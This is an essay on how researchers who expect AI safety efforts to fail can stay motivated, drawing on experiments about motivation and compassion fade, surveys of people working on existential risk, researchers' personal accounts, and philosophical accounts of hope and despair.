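Suppose the researcher gives herself an 80% chance of finishing a sound piece of work, a 40% chance that other people will then use it, and a 0.1% chance that it will decide whether humanity survives. The three values are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.001. Nearly all her motivation comes from the first two steps, and it would hardly change if she lowered her estimate of the last chance a hundredfold. This would explain how someone could keep working after losing most of her hope. It also means she could keep publishing papers just as energetically when they no longer helped humanity survive.

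Another psychologist, Albert Bandura, distinguished self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out an action, from her beliefs about what the action will bring about. A nurse may be sure that she can give an injection correctly but doubt that the drug works. Likewise, the researcher can believe that she is able to do good research and that it would help a little, and still expect the world as a whole to fail. Bandura thought that people won't try to produce results if they believe they can't. On his view, her pessimism about humanity threatens her motivation mainly if she also comes to doubt her own abilities, or to doubt that good research makes any difference.

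### A small share of a large problem

Even someone who trusts her own abilities may feel that her contribution is too small to bother with. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested this feeling in three experiments (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1996). In the first, 54 economics students imagined being officials in a small developing country and compared programmes it could fund. Two programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera by providing clean water. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000.

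The students compared each camp separately with a domestic programme for roads or jobs, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When the researchers later asked where it was better to save lives, 44% said the small camp and 14% the large one, although nearly all had just agreed that both programmes would save the same number of lives.

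There could be sensible reasons for this. Handing out scarce water in a huge camp might start a riot, or the people saved might catch cholera again. But only one student mentioned riots, and seven mentioned infection, though some of those seven gave it as a reason to prefer the large camp.

In the second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a plane carrying equipment that could keep about 1,500 people alive. The equipment would meet another 45% of the need in a small camp and another 2% in a large one. The researchers also varied the chance that the equipment would work. They left out of their analysis the students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

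| | Average benefit rating (0–8) | Would send the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Small camp | 6.46 | 93% |
| Large camp | 4.54 | 59% |
| Equipment certain to work | 5.67 | 78% |
| Equipment 60% likely to work | 5.33 | 74% |

A larger camp lowered the rating by 30%, although the plane could save the same number of lives. A 40% chance of complete failure lowered it by only 6%, although it cut the expected number of lives saved from 1,500 to 900. The students were much more sensitive to how much of the problem would remain than to the risk of achieving nothing. The plane still had a 60% chance of success, far higher than one in a thousand, so this result doesn't show that long odds don't bother people. Still, the 89.9 points of risk that the researcher's work can't remove may discourage her more than the thought that it will probably change nothing.

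The third experiment suggests a partial remedy. In it, 165 students imagined running a charity and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. They answered for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About two-thirds of the students required more lives saved for the bigger diseases, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, with a median of 100.

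The same students then ranked three treatments with all the numbers side by side. One treatment would save 10,000 of the 15,000 victims of the smallest disease, and another would save 20,000 of the 290,000 victims of the largest. This time, only about 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of victims saved. The researcher can similarly compare her own cut in risk with an equal cut from a much lower starting risk.

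Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, found the same tendency in people's willingness to pay. People would pay less for government medical insurance against a disease if more of its victims were incurable, even when the number who could be cured was the same. In a second experiment, he described a reduction in risk either as a percentage or as a number of lives saved. The description didn't change what people would pay, although they knew some of the risks were more common than others, so equal percentages meant different numbers of lives. He attributes these results to people confusing proportions with differences. In a review from the same year, *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, he argues that people often judge a good by its importance and ignore how much of it they would get.

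Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, restates the conclusion of the refugee experiments, which he helped to run. People will go to great lengths to protect a life if it is the only one in danger, but they value the same life less when many others are at risk. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* adds that compassion sometimes falls, rather than just levelling off, as the number of victims grows. Extinction would have more victims than any other disaster, so these effects should be strongest there. But in all these experiments people were valuing programmes that someone else would carry out, and people may feel differently about work they are good at and chose themselves.

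### The people one cannot help

The students who undervalued the large camp may have been making a mistake about proportions, or they may have felt bad about everyone the water would not reach. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga tried to isolate that feeling in *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015). They gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and a letter from Save the Children. Some students read about one hungry child. Others read about two and learned that their money would go to only one of them. The first group offered 26.5 kronor on average and the second 20.2, about a quarter less.

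This was the only experiment in the series that measured giving, and the paper later describes the donations as hypothetical. The second group didn't know which child they would be helping, which might have put them off giving. The other experiments removed that uncertainty but measured only feelings, mainly the "warm glow" people expect to feel when they do good.

In the largest of them, 543 Americans rated the glow they would feel from helping, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when they saw one child they could help, 50.8 when they also saw one they couldn't help, and 47.1 when they also saw six they couldn't help. The instructions said plainly that they couldn't help the other children.

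The experimenters then replaced the six children with meaningless shapes, and the glow returned. When they used unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child, including one of a shark, the glow fell about as much as it had with the children. This suggests that the effect comes more from a bad feeling, whatever its source, spoiling a good one than from reasoning about proportions. It would also explain why putting the options side by side, which helped so much in the refugee experiments, made little difference here. Students who rated several cases in turn still expected less glow from helping six children while a seventh went without than from helping one child on her own.

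Pessimism might weaken the researcher's motivation in the same way, even if she has the arithmetic right. She could know that her work has an expected value of thousands of lives and get no satisfaction from it, because thinking about the work also makes her think about everybody's death. In that case, rechecking the numbers won't help her much, but spending less of the day thinking about the outcome may. A weaker warm glow might not make her work less, though. Västfjäll and colleagues point out that guilt and other bad feelings can move people to act, and that the link between warm glow and giving is unclear in situations like these.

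### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, since it is also a vast problem that each person can do only a little to solve. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short exercises and messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about climate change, said whether they would share a fact about it on social media, and could choose to do the tedious job of checking pages of numbers. The researchers paid for a tree for each page a participant checked, up to eight pages.

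Gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change raised the willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But people who read them planted fewer trees than the control group. None of the eleven exercises increased tree planting, and several reduced it. The gloomy messages also seemed to lower support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

The messages may have made people feel helpless, so that planting a tree seemed futile. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also suggest an explanation based on time. The exercises that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on the survey may have wanted to finish it. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other exercises appeared to increase planting, although some of the negative effects remained. The researchers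 also considered whether people who had promised to share information felt they had already done enough. That seems unlikely, because those who were willing to share planted more trees.

The messages described how bad climate change would be, not that efforts to stop it would fail. In an expectancy-value theory, bad news about the consequences should increase effort, because it makes success more valuable, unless people also conclude that success is less likely. Another exercise, which was meant to persuade people that collective action works, came closer to testing expected success. It strengthened support for climate policies but did not increase tree planting either. So the study gives little reason to think that optimism about the outcome would have produced more work.

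### When fear and anger help

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, got a different result with a different kind of bad news. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group, then asked how much the participants intended to do things like flying less, donating and volunteering. The most effective exercise was imagining living through a bad future that people had failed to prevent. It increased fear and anger as well as the intention to act. Writing a letter for a child to read once grown up was a close second and increased anger, hope and determination.

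Imagining a good future brought about by climate action did not strengthen people's intention to act. Information about how much various actions reduce emissions did not either, although it made people think those actions have more impact. Of the 17 exercises, 13 strengthened people's belief in the impact of such actions, but only six strengthened their intention to take them. The most effective exercise was not among the 13. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient to make people act.

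This result would surprise anyone who thinks motivation depends mainly on expected success, but it has limits. The question about impact concerned what would happen if many people took an action, and a person can be sure that the climate would benefit if everyone flew less while being equally sure that they won't. People could also still prevent the imagined disaster, so the exercise shows the effect of danger more than despair. Finally, people can easily report an intention without acting on it. Nobody knows how many of the Americans flew less afterwards, and when Vlasceanu and colleagues measured actual work, the results were worse.

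Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, found a similar complication with hope in her surveys of young people. Those who were hopeful because of what they and others could do about climate change did more for the environment, while those who were hopeful because they thought the problem was exaggerated did less. The surveys can't show whether the hope or the action came first, but they suggest that asking whether optimists do more than pessimists is too crude, because some optimists think nothing needs to be done.

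### Low expectations as a method

Some people work better when they expect to do badly. In 1986 the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described a strategy they called defensive pessimism. Before an exam, some anxious students who had usually done well set their expectations low and went over everything that might go wrong. This helped them control their anxiety and prepare. In an experiment, such students performed worse if they were told they could expect to do well than if they were left to worry.

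This shows that low expectations need not reduce effort, and that reassurance can backfire. But studying could fix most of the problems the students imagined. The researcher can use the method on an experiment or a grant application, but it is harder to see how she could use it on the fate of humanity, where many of the things that might go wrong are beyond her control.

Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer compared graduates who enjoyed daydreams about their future careers with graduates who thought they would probably find a job. The more pleasant the daydreams, the fewer applications the graduates had sent two years later and the fewer offers they had received. Those who expected to succeed did better than those who didn't, though this may be partly because graduates with good qualifications had reason to be confident. These results count against picturing success as if it had already arrived,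 but not against expecting it, so they only partly support the case for pessimism that Oettingen's work is often used to make.

The exercises that Sinclair and colleagues tested fit this pattern. Picturing a better world did little, but making a detailed plan that included the obstacles raised people's intentions to act. A pessimist can list obstacles as well as anyone and is unlikely to daydream, so she is at no disadvantage in this kind of planning.

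### From students to specialists

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task. In the longest experiment, people worked for 20 minutes on each of two tasks for a small prize. The researcher will spend roughly 50,000 hours on her problem, and her situation differs from theirs in several ways that could matter.

She has reasons to work that don't depend on the outcome. A salary, a deadline and a colleague waiting for her results will get her to work on days when everything feels pointless, whereas a survey participant who feels that way can close the window. Pessimism should therefore reduce her effort less than it reduces participants' effort in the laboratory. But mild discouragement that leads a student to complete one fewer page of numbers may accumulate over thirty years until it drives a researcher out of the field,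 and a 20-minute experiment could not detect that.

The researcher also formed her own expectations, whereas Atkinson assigned the odds in his experiment and the students believed him. This let him separate the effect of the odds from everything else about the students. The researcher is pessimistic because of what she has learned, and the same knowledge may make her better at her job. Even if pessimistic specialists worked harder than optimistic ones, that wouldn't show that pessimism increases effort, because the people it discouraged most may have already left or never applied.

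Finally, none of these studies tested someone like her, who is good at her work, believes it helps a little, and expects the whole effort to fail. Each dealt with a separate part of her situation. Atkinson and Feather varied the chance of success at a task that depended on the person's own performance. The refugee experiments varied the share of a problem that a fixed amount of help would solve, and the climate studies varied how people felt about a danger.

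The direct evidence is therefore too weak to give her a number for her estimate, but she can still work out how large the effect would have to be to change her decision. If pessimism reduced her effort by a tenth throughout her career, and results were proportional to effort, she would avert 14.4 microdooms instead of 16. That difference is trivial compared with the other uncertainties, some of which are factors of a hundred. If pessimism halved her effort, she would still avert 8 microdooms, or save 64,000 present lives in expectation. That loss of effort alone would seldom make her prefer a career outside the field.

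Her motivation matters more when she compares jobs within the field. Suppose one job would avert 16 microdooms at full effort, but she finds it so bleak that she would manage only 40% of that, while another would avert 10 and hold her interest. She would avert 6.4 microdooms in the first job and 10 in the second. She can't learn from laboratory averages how she would react to either job, so a trial of several months is probably better evidence, provided she records what she finishes as well as how she feels.

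## How do researchers who think the problem probably lost keep working?

Researchers who expect AI safety to fail have described what that is like, but hardly anyone has measured it. Surveys of people in the field mix pessimists with optimists and miss those who have already left. Nobody seems to have compared how long pessimists and optimists stay in the field or how much they get done. The best evidence is therefore testimony from people who chose to write about their feelings or agreed to talk to a reporter.

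### What surveys have found

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. He presented the results on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The number of people who answered each question varied from 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg gave no response rate when he introduced the results, and people who find the work hard may have been more likely to take part.

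The respondents chose their difficulties from a list:

| Difficulty | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median answer was six. Fifty-two percent said these difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

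Hopelessness, the item closest to pessimism, was less than half as common as trouble switching off. More of these people seem to struggle to stop working than to start. But the survey combined hopelessness with depression, and anyone who had lost all hope may have left before Greenberg's survey.

Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no answer option for people the work had helped. Greenberg compares this with behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients go back to things they used to enjoy. They predict how much they will enjoy each activity, and usually enjoy it more than they predicted. If he is right, a pessimist who stops working because they think nothing matters may feel worse.

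It is hard to tell how much of the distress comes from thinking about extinction. One reader compared the results with a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% of whom had considered leaving because work was affecting their mental health. Another replied that AI safety has more money than academia, so it should be less stressful. But many people in AI safety also move from one short contract to the next. MATS, the training programme, followed 18 people who had finished an extended stay, and five months later three of them were unemployed.

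MATS also reports that about 80% of its former participants still work in AI safety, but this figure doesn't show why the others left. Nobody has measured how much work the field loses to distress. One writer asked an AI model for an estimate, got 6–7% of total output, and guessed that the real figure was higher. The estimate is little more than a guess, but in a field of 1,100 people it would amount to the work of about 70.

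Doubt about the field's progress is common among researchers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* describes an older survey in which alignment researchers generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment. A researcher could hold that view and still expect humanity to survive, for instance because governments might stop dangerous projects.

### Slowing down, changing direction and leaving

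Yudkowsky says in his "Death With Dignity" post that he burned himself out to some degree in the years when survival looked like an even chance. He does not regret it, because he would not have wanted the world to end without anyone having tried. But he had never meant to keep up that pace forever, and once he thought the world was probably ending anyway, he felt he could be a little kinder to himself.

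In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish reports talking to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly sure that the effect was real but did not know how large it was. Bandura's theory would predict such an effect, since someone who hears that all plans fail may stop believing that good research makes any difference.

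Ruby Bloom has written about his own pessimism twice. In a short guide from April 2022, he told readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and find out what worked for them, and he warned against rash or unilateral action. When he wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), he still thought this advice was good but no longer thought it was enough. He compares his situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that he and everybody he knows have it. The loss feels greater to him because he had expected technology to let people live for thousands of years.

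Bloom had become a father the year before. He wants his daughter to flourish, but he cannot promise her that she will even reach adolescence. His wife wrote the child a letter saying that they might not be able to offer her a good world but hoped to offer her a good childhood. Bloom still enjoys meals, music and time with his daughter, though sometimes a little less because the danger is on his mind. He also keeps working, hoping his efforts will leave people better placed if something unexpectedly good happens.

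In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, had taken sick leave because of stress. According to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a Korean account of the article, a Google DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible task. More than a dozen senior researchers had left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind within two years after raising concerns about safety. Hieu Pham, a former OpenAI employee, went home to Vietnam and described the damage to his mental health as real and frightening.

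Worry about AI was only part of the stress at AISI, and the other causes could affect optimists too. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of the same article, also mentions tight schedules for testing models before their release. A former employee said that believing one is working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

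Most of the people who publicly explained their departures did not say they had given up hope. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Jacob Coxon left the same company in September, writing that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote, in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, that he was optimistic about the potential for coordination. He left because he did not want to take part in a race he thought companies could still slow down.

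*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. The two men saw the danger in much the same way, but Coxon quit and Hubinger was still working there, so a gloomy view of AI does not by itself determine whether somebody stays.

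New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of the three companies in October. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, lists several reasons for leaving. Some feared losing control of AI or objected to military work, while others thought they could study unemployment better from outside. The commentator thinks they already knew about the danger when they joined, but later lost trust in the companies' leaders. This loss of trust fits Coxon's account better than despair would.

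MIRI's turn towards policy in 2023 is a better example of pessimism changing what people do. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute had not solved alignment and that other well-known research programmes would not solve it in time either. If he had thought the research was going well, MIRI would have had less reason to look for another approach.

### Goals that a pessimist can reach

Yudkowsky advises people to stop investing all their feelings in a reward that will probably never come and to aim instead for dignity, which they can get. He adds, half playfully, that someone who earns humanity one point of dignity earns a hundred for herself. Researchers are then likely to earn some dignity this year even if they don't expect to save the world. Atkinson's and Raynor's models suggest this might work because most of a person's motivation comes from steps whose outcome is in real doubt.

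He does not ask anyone to stop grieving. He writes that he regrets the expected death of his planet and that pretending otherwise would be beneath his dignity. He advises anyone who needs to break down to do it in private or with a trusted friend, because public panic would make other people associate the belief with foolish behaviour.

One commenter defended dignity as a way to compare plans, because a person may sense that one plan is more dignified than another even when both seem to leave no chance of survival. This helps only if the plans that seem more dignified also give better odds of survival, and Yudkowsky's own examples suggest that they might not. He thinks humanity would die with more dignity if somebody had first warned the managers of the fatal project, and he calls this a better look on the tombstone, but a plan could achieve that without making survival any more likely.

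Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, wrote a post against using dignity points as motivation. One reason to agree with him is that most people already care about what the points stand for. A father looking for a treatment for his sick child does not need a score to keep going. But this argument is less helpful to people whose concern for humanity has gone numb, and they are the ones Yudkowsky was trying to reach.

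Ladish objects mainly to the associations of the phrase. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. He would rather imagine a card player who keeps watching for her outs until the game is over. Ladish also enjoys thinking about a glorious future, which helps him to get up in the morning. (The graduates who daydreamed about their careers sent fewer applications, so this may not suit everyone.)

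He is very confident that talk of dying with dignity is bad for him, but only somewhat confident that outs are a useful idea for people like him. One commenter said the phrase about outs gave him the illusion of having a philosophy of life without directing his attention anywhere useful, and he suspected that other readers liked it because it was less depressing than Yudkowsky's. That would be a good reason to use it for encouragement, as long as they chose their projects on other grounds.

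### Calm, sunk costs and defiance

A pessimist can also keep the original goal and change how she feels about the odds. In *Detach the Grim-o-Meter*, Soares recommends separating mood from forecast, so that bad news about the world does not automatically make a person grim. Ladish says he has detached his own grim-o-meter because it wasn't helping him. But a person who stops feeling grim about the forecast may also stop thinking about it. Bloom asks whether someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it.

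The post *Being at peace with doom* recommends calm without hope. This could free the energy people spend wishing things were otherwise, but calm can turn into resignation. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg about his survey, he answers that worry by saying that acceptance means a person stops mentally fighting reality so that she can act, like a patient who accepts that she will probably die and still does everything she can to improve her chances.

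Bloom's version is narrower, in that he accepts his feelings but not the situation that causes them. He thinks that almost any emotion is tolerable and that fighting it makes it worse. When he lets himself feel sadness about the future alongside his other feelings, it often fades into the background for a while. He has a reminder of this tattooed on his wrist. His approach draws on established therapies, but he says he has never found a source that describes it as he uses it, so evidence about those therapies supports it only indirectly.

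*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* compares unavoidable doom to a sunk cost, money that can't be recovered. The 89.9 points of risk that the researcher's work can't remove are such a cost, so they should not affect her choice. Bloom similarly argues that someone who has lost $999,000 of her million dollars in a fire would hardly burn the last thousand.

But the 89.9 points are a forecast, unlike money already lost in a fire. Someone who had treated them as lost in early 2022 might have missed the opportunity for policy work that appeared a year later. The comparison may also do little to ease her grief, since people whose money burns still mind losing it.

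Defiance is the motive that depends least on the forecast. A defiant person works because she refuses to let the catastrophe happen unopposed, and she can refuse whatever the odds. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had meant dignity in this sense, the dignity of a soldier who keeps fighting to the end. Greenberg mentions his grandfather, who went to fight the Nazis when he had good reason to fear that they would take over the world.

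Defiance has some support from the exercise in which Americans imagined a bad climate future, which raised both their anger and their intention to act. But a soldier has an enemy and usually a commander, while a researcher may have neither. A defiant researcher may find it hard to abandon a failing project because stopping feels like surrender. Defiance also requires an opponent, and if she chooses a company or a colleague, she may lose people whose help she needs. Yudkowsky's warning about public panic also applies to public anger if that anger makes sensible beliefs look unhinged.

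Nobody has tested these attitudes against one another. Their advocates mostly report what helped them, and someone who tried the same attitude without success would be less likely to post about it. A researcher can reasonably try several and keep whichever lets her work and sleep, but she has reason to be warier of one that cheers her up by changing her estimate of the odds.

### Should feelings match the forecast?

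Besides technique, Bloom and Greenberg disagree about what a person who expects a catastrophe should feel. Bloom thinks her feelings should roughly match that expectation, at least some of the time, while Greenberg thinks she should feel whatever helps her act well.

Bloom thinks emotions guide action, as thoughts do, so getting rid of an unpleasant one can mean losing a warning. He accepts two ways to change a feeling, making one's beliefs truer and changing the world. He rejects believing something comforting and false, as well as distractions that make a person worse at dealing with the cause of the feeling. He also thinks humanity is in danger largely because people believe what is pleasant and convenient, so a safety researcher who did the same would be adding to the problem.

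Rodriguez is drawn to this view. She says she worries too much about many things, but that extinction probably deserves more worry than it gets. Greenberg concedes that the usual therapy exercise of weighing the evidence for and against a fear does not help here. Someone who has studied the evidence for years will only reach the same conclusion again.

Greenberg replies that fear prepares the body for a short burst of drastic action. Over months it harms digestion, rest and judgement without reducing the danger. Even grief comes and goes, though the loss is permanent. A few days after a death, a bereaved person may eat breakfast without thinking about the loss and then feel overwhelmed in the afternoon. Greenberg thinks this is how emotions should work, because nobody could function if they were constantly sad.

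He then borrows a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns and asks Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controls how much fear she feels. She says she would turn it a long way down, though not to zero. Until then she had thought her fear was proportionate. Her answer suggests that a person can think a feeling fits the facts and still want to feel less of it.

Greenberg applies the same reasoning to news about AI. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, an alarming story only reminds readers of something they already knew. He doubts that facing the news toughens them, though they may believe it does. A friend of his flies regularly but is still terrified, because he studies the weather before every trip and cancels if it looks doubtful. The friend learns only that flying is safe for people who keep checking. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day.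 A specialist needs more than that, but she can choose a few reliable sources and stop looking between checks.

The two views are closer than they look. Bloom also recommends sleep, hobbies and time with friends, and he thinks people should spend some of their time, but not all of it, thinking about doom. Because most people do this too little, he has decided to risk doing it too much. Greenberg, in turn, does not want anyone to pretend that extinction would be less bad than it would be.

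Greenberg's argument is more convincing about daily mood. On an ordinary day, nothing the researcher does depends on whether she feels 90% or 60% doomed. But some decisions do depend on the forecast, such as how much to save for old age or whether a new project suits the time left, and she would make those badly if she avoided the subject entirely. She could consult the forecast only when a decision depends on it. Bloom's rules seem to permit this, since it does not make her worse at her work.

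Keeping mood and forecast apart also matters because each can worsen the other. Bloom warns that depression makes every prediction gloomier. He also notices a temptation to settle on certain doom, because certainty is easier to bear than doubt and makes further bad news hurt less. Suppose a bad month lowers the researcher's estimate of survival from 10% to 5%. On the logistic curve, she will now think her work achieves only about half as much. If that depresses her further, she could talk herself out of a useful career without having learned anything new about AI.

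They also differ over hope. Rodriguez divides possible futures into those that are doomed whatever she does, those that are safe whatever she does, and those in which effort matters. She lets herself feel sad about the doomed ones and acts for the last group. Greenberg adds that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that anything short of certainty leaves room for hope. Bloom guesses that there might still be a 3% or 5% chance and works partly for its sake, but he won't use it to cheer himself up. He and Rodriguez would probably do much the same things on a given day, but her method is riskier for choosing a plan, because the futures she sets aside may include some in which the plan would do harm.

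### How hard to work, and for how long

The arithmetic that justifies the researcher's career can make rest look indefensible. If 50,000 hours of work save an expected 128,000 present lives, each hour saves about two and a half, and spending a four-hour evening with her children seems to mean saving ten fewer people. One person in Greenberg's survey wrote that the need is effectively unlimited, so the thought "I did enough today" almost never comes.

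The average value of a researcher's hours overstates what one more hour is worth. An extra hour at the end of a long day is worth less than her best hour in the morning, and if it makes her more likely to quit, it may be worth less than nothing. Greenberg compares her to an Olympic athlete, who rests because she wants to win. Rodriguez attributes some of her own guilt to feeling special, as though a few more hours a week might decide the fate of the world, and to wanting other people to admire how hard she works.

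Guilt gets work done, so people are afraid to give it up. Greenberg borrows the term "dirty fuel" for motivating oneself through self-criticism, and suggests trying other motives, such as curiosity or company, on low-stakes tasks. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Rodriguez that after some years many of these clients alternate between sprinting and collapsing. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout, and procrastinating a lot while burned out.

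People usually accept this because they have short timelines, meaning they forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon. If only three years remain, there is little value in protecting one's health for thirty. To see when that reasoning holds, suppose that dangerous systems will arrive in either three years or thirty, and that a researcher's work is useful only until then. At a steady pace, she does one unit of work a year. If she sprints, she does 1.3 units a year for three years, and her output after that depends on how well she recovers.

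| Choice | Work done if 3 years remain | Work done if 30 years remain | Sprint is better if the chance of 3 years exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 3 | 30 | – |
| Sprint, then a year of rest and full recovery | 3.9 | 29.9 | 10% |
| Sprint, then 80% of her old pace | 3.9 | 25.5 | 83% |
| Sprint, then leave the field | 3.9 | 3.9 | 97% |

Whether a researcher should sprint depends at least as much on how well she would recover from burnout as on her forecast. If a year off would restore her completely, even a modest chance of short timelines justifies the sprint, but if she would burn out for good, she needs to be almost certain that timelines are short. People rarely know in advance how well they would recover, though someone who has already collapsed once has some evidence.

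The extra 30% is also a generous assumption. If long hours make her so tired and careless that she gains only 10%, the threshold with a year of rest rises from 10% to 70%. But a year of work may be worth more when little time remains, because fewer people will have a chance to contribute. If it were worth five times as much, she should sprint at an 85% chance of short timelines even if she had to leave the field afterwards.

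A pessimist often has a reason to discount the short case instead. If three years are too few to solve the problem, survival is very unlikely in that case, and on the logistic curve her extra work achieves little. This is roughly why Yudkowsky eased off, and Bloom agrees that it makes less sense to sacrifice the present when humanity is at the bottom of the curve. Bloom also mentions Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong, who imagines the versions of oneself in different worlds agreeing that those whose efforts count for more will work harder while the others spend more time on hobbies.

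A mistaken sprint can harm people's lives as well as their work. Some people put off having children, or decide against it, because they think the next few years may be the most important of their careers. If they are wrong about the date, a year of rest will not give them back that choice. Others neglect their health. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026), a writer trying to enter the field from a region with few connections to it, describes mistaking repeated signs of illness for failures of discipline. The writer's difficulties had begun many years earlier, so AI was not their only cause.

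makataomu also put off writing the post for about six months because timelines seemed short. They still seem short to the author, who now thinks that people can improve their lives fairly quickly and should do so anyway. The arithmetic supports this even in the urgent case. Someone who has three years left and is working at 80% of her capacity will do 2.4 years' worth of work if she carries on. If three months off would restore her fully, she will do 2.75.

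## Can it be reasonable to hope or persist against the odds?

Someone who tells a discouraged researcher to "stay hopeful" may want her to believe that success is likely, to hope for it, or to keep working for it. She can do any of these without the others. If she puts humanity's chance of survival at 10%, she can still hope and work for it. A patient waiting for a test result can hope for good news even though nothing he does will affect the result. And someone who believes that humanity will probably be fine may do nothing to protect it.

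She should base her beliefs about the odds on the evidence, and her decision to do the work on the good it can do. It is less clear what should determine whether she hopes.

### What is hope?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), most philosophers start from a standard account in which a person hopes for something if she wants it and believes it is possible but not certain. Any probability above zero is enough. An optimist, by contrast, thinks the outcome is more likely than not, or at least more likely than other people think, given the evidence. A person can therefore hope for a miraculous cure without being an optimist, and the researcher can hope for survival whether its probability is 10% or 0.1%.

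The philosopher Ariel Meirav objects that two people can want the same thing equally and agree about its probability, yet one hopes while the other despairs. The standard account can't explain how two researchers who both badly want survival and both put it at 10% could differ in this way. It also doesn't explain how hope keeps people going when the odds are poor.

Luc Bovens suggests that a hopeful person also pictures the outcome. He thinks this is pleasant in itself, and that thinking about someone's well-being is part of loving them, so hope can be worthwhile even when it changes nothing. But a despairing parent can also picture her children grown up, and picturing this may be what hurts her. Andrew Chignell therefore distinguishes hope from despair by what people attend to. A hopeful researcher dwells on the fact that survival is possible, while a despairing one dwells on how improbable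 it is.

Philip Pettit thinks that hope, in its stronger form, means acting as if the desired outcome will happen or has a good chance of happening, much as a cautious person acts as if a feared outcome will happen. This can steady a hopeful person, because her effort no longer rises and falls with every piece of news. Adrienne Martin replies that hopeful people usually accept the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try, rather than acting as if they were better. For example, a patient can join a drug trial for a 5% chance of being cured without pretending that the chance is 50%.

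On Martin's account, a hopeful person treats the chance as high enough to permit activities such as planning and daydreaming, and treats her desire for the outcome as a reason to do them. Her hope is rational as long as these activities serve her ends. Critics say this makes hope too reflective, since people sometimes go on hoping when they think they shouldn't. But Martin's account suits the researcher better than Pettit's because it lets her hope without raising her estimate of the chance of survival. If she acted as if survival were likely, she could easily choose plans that work only in favorable cases and do harm in the rest.

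### What despair adds to pessimism

Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, describe despair as an intense emotion with three parts. The person sees some terrible event as very likely, certain, or already having happened. She suffers, usually severely. And she often stops doing things that might prevent the event. A pessimist who neither suffers nor stops working is therefore not in despair.

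In one of Menges and Altehenger's examples, a woman from Kiritimati, a Pacific atoll, expects rising seas to drive her from her home. She withdraws and loses motivation. Yet they allow that someone who despairs of a future loss may still think she can do something to prevent it, while knowing that she will probably fail. Her despair makes her likely to give up, but it gives her no new reason to do so.

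They also argue that despair has some value. It lets a person fully take in how bad the situation is, and the loss of motivation can serve as a "reflective break" in which she reconsiders her values and looks for new strategies. They don't claim that anyone ought to despair. The reflective break seems easier to get in other ways, since a researcher can take a month off to rethink her plans without despairing. Taking in how bad things are is closer to Ruby Bloom's view that feelings should roughly match the forecast. But even if despair fits the 90% chance of catastrophe, it can mislead her about her own work, which may be useful whether or not humanity survives.

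### The climber's leap

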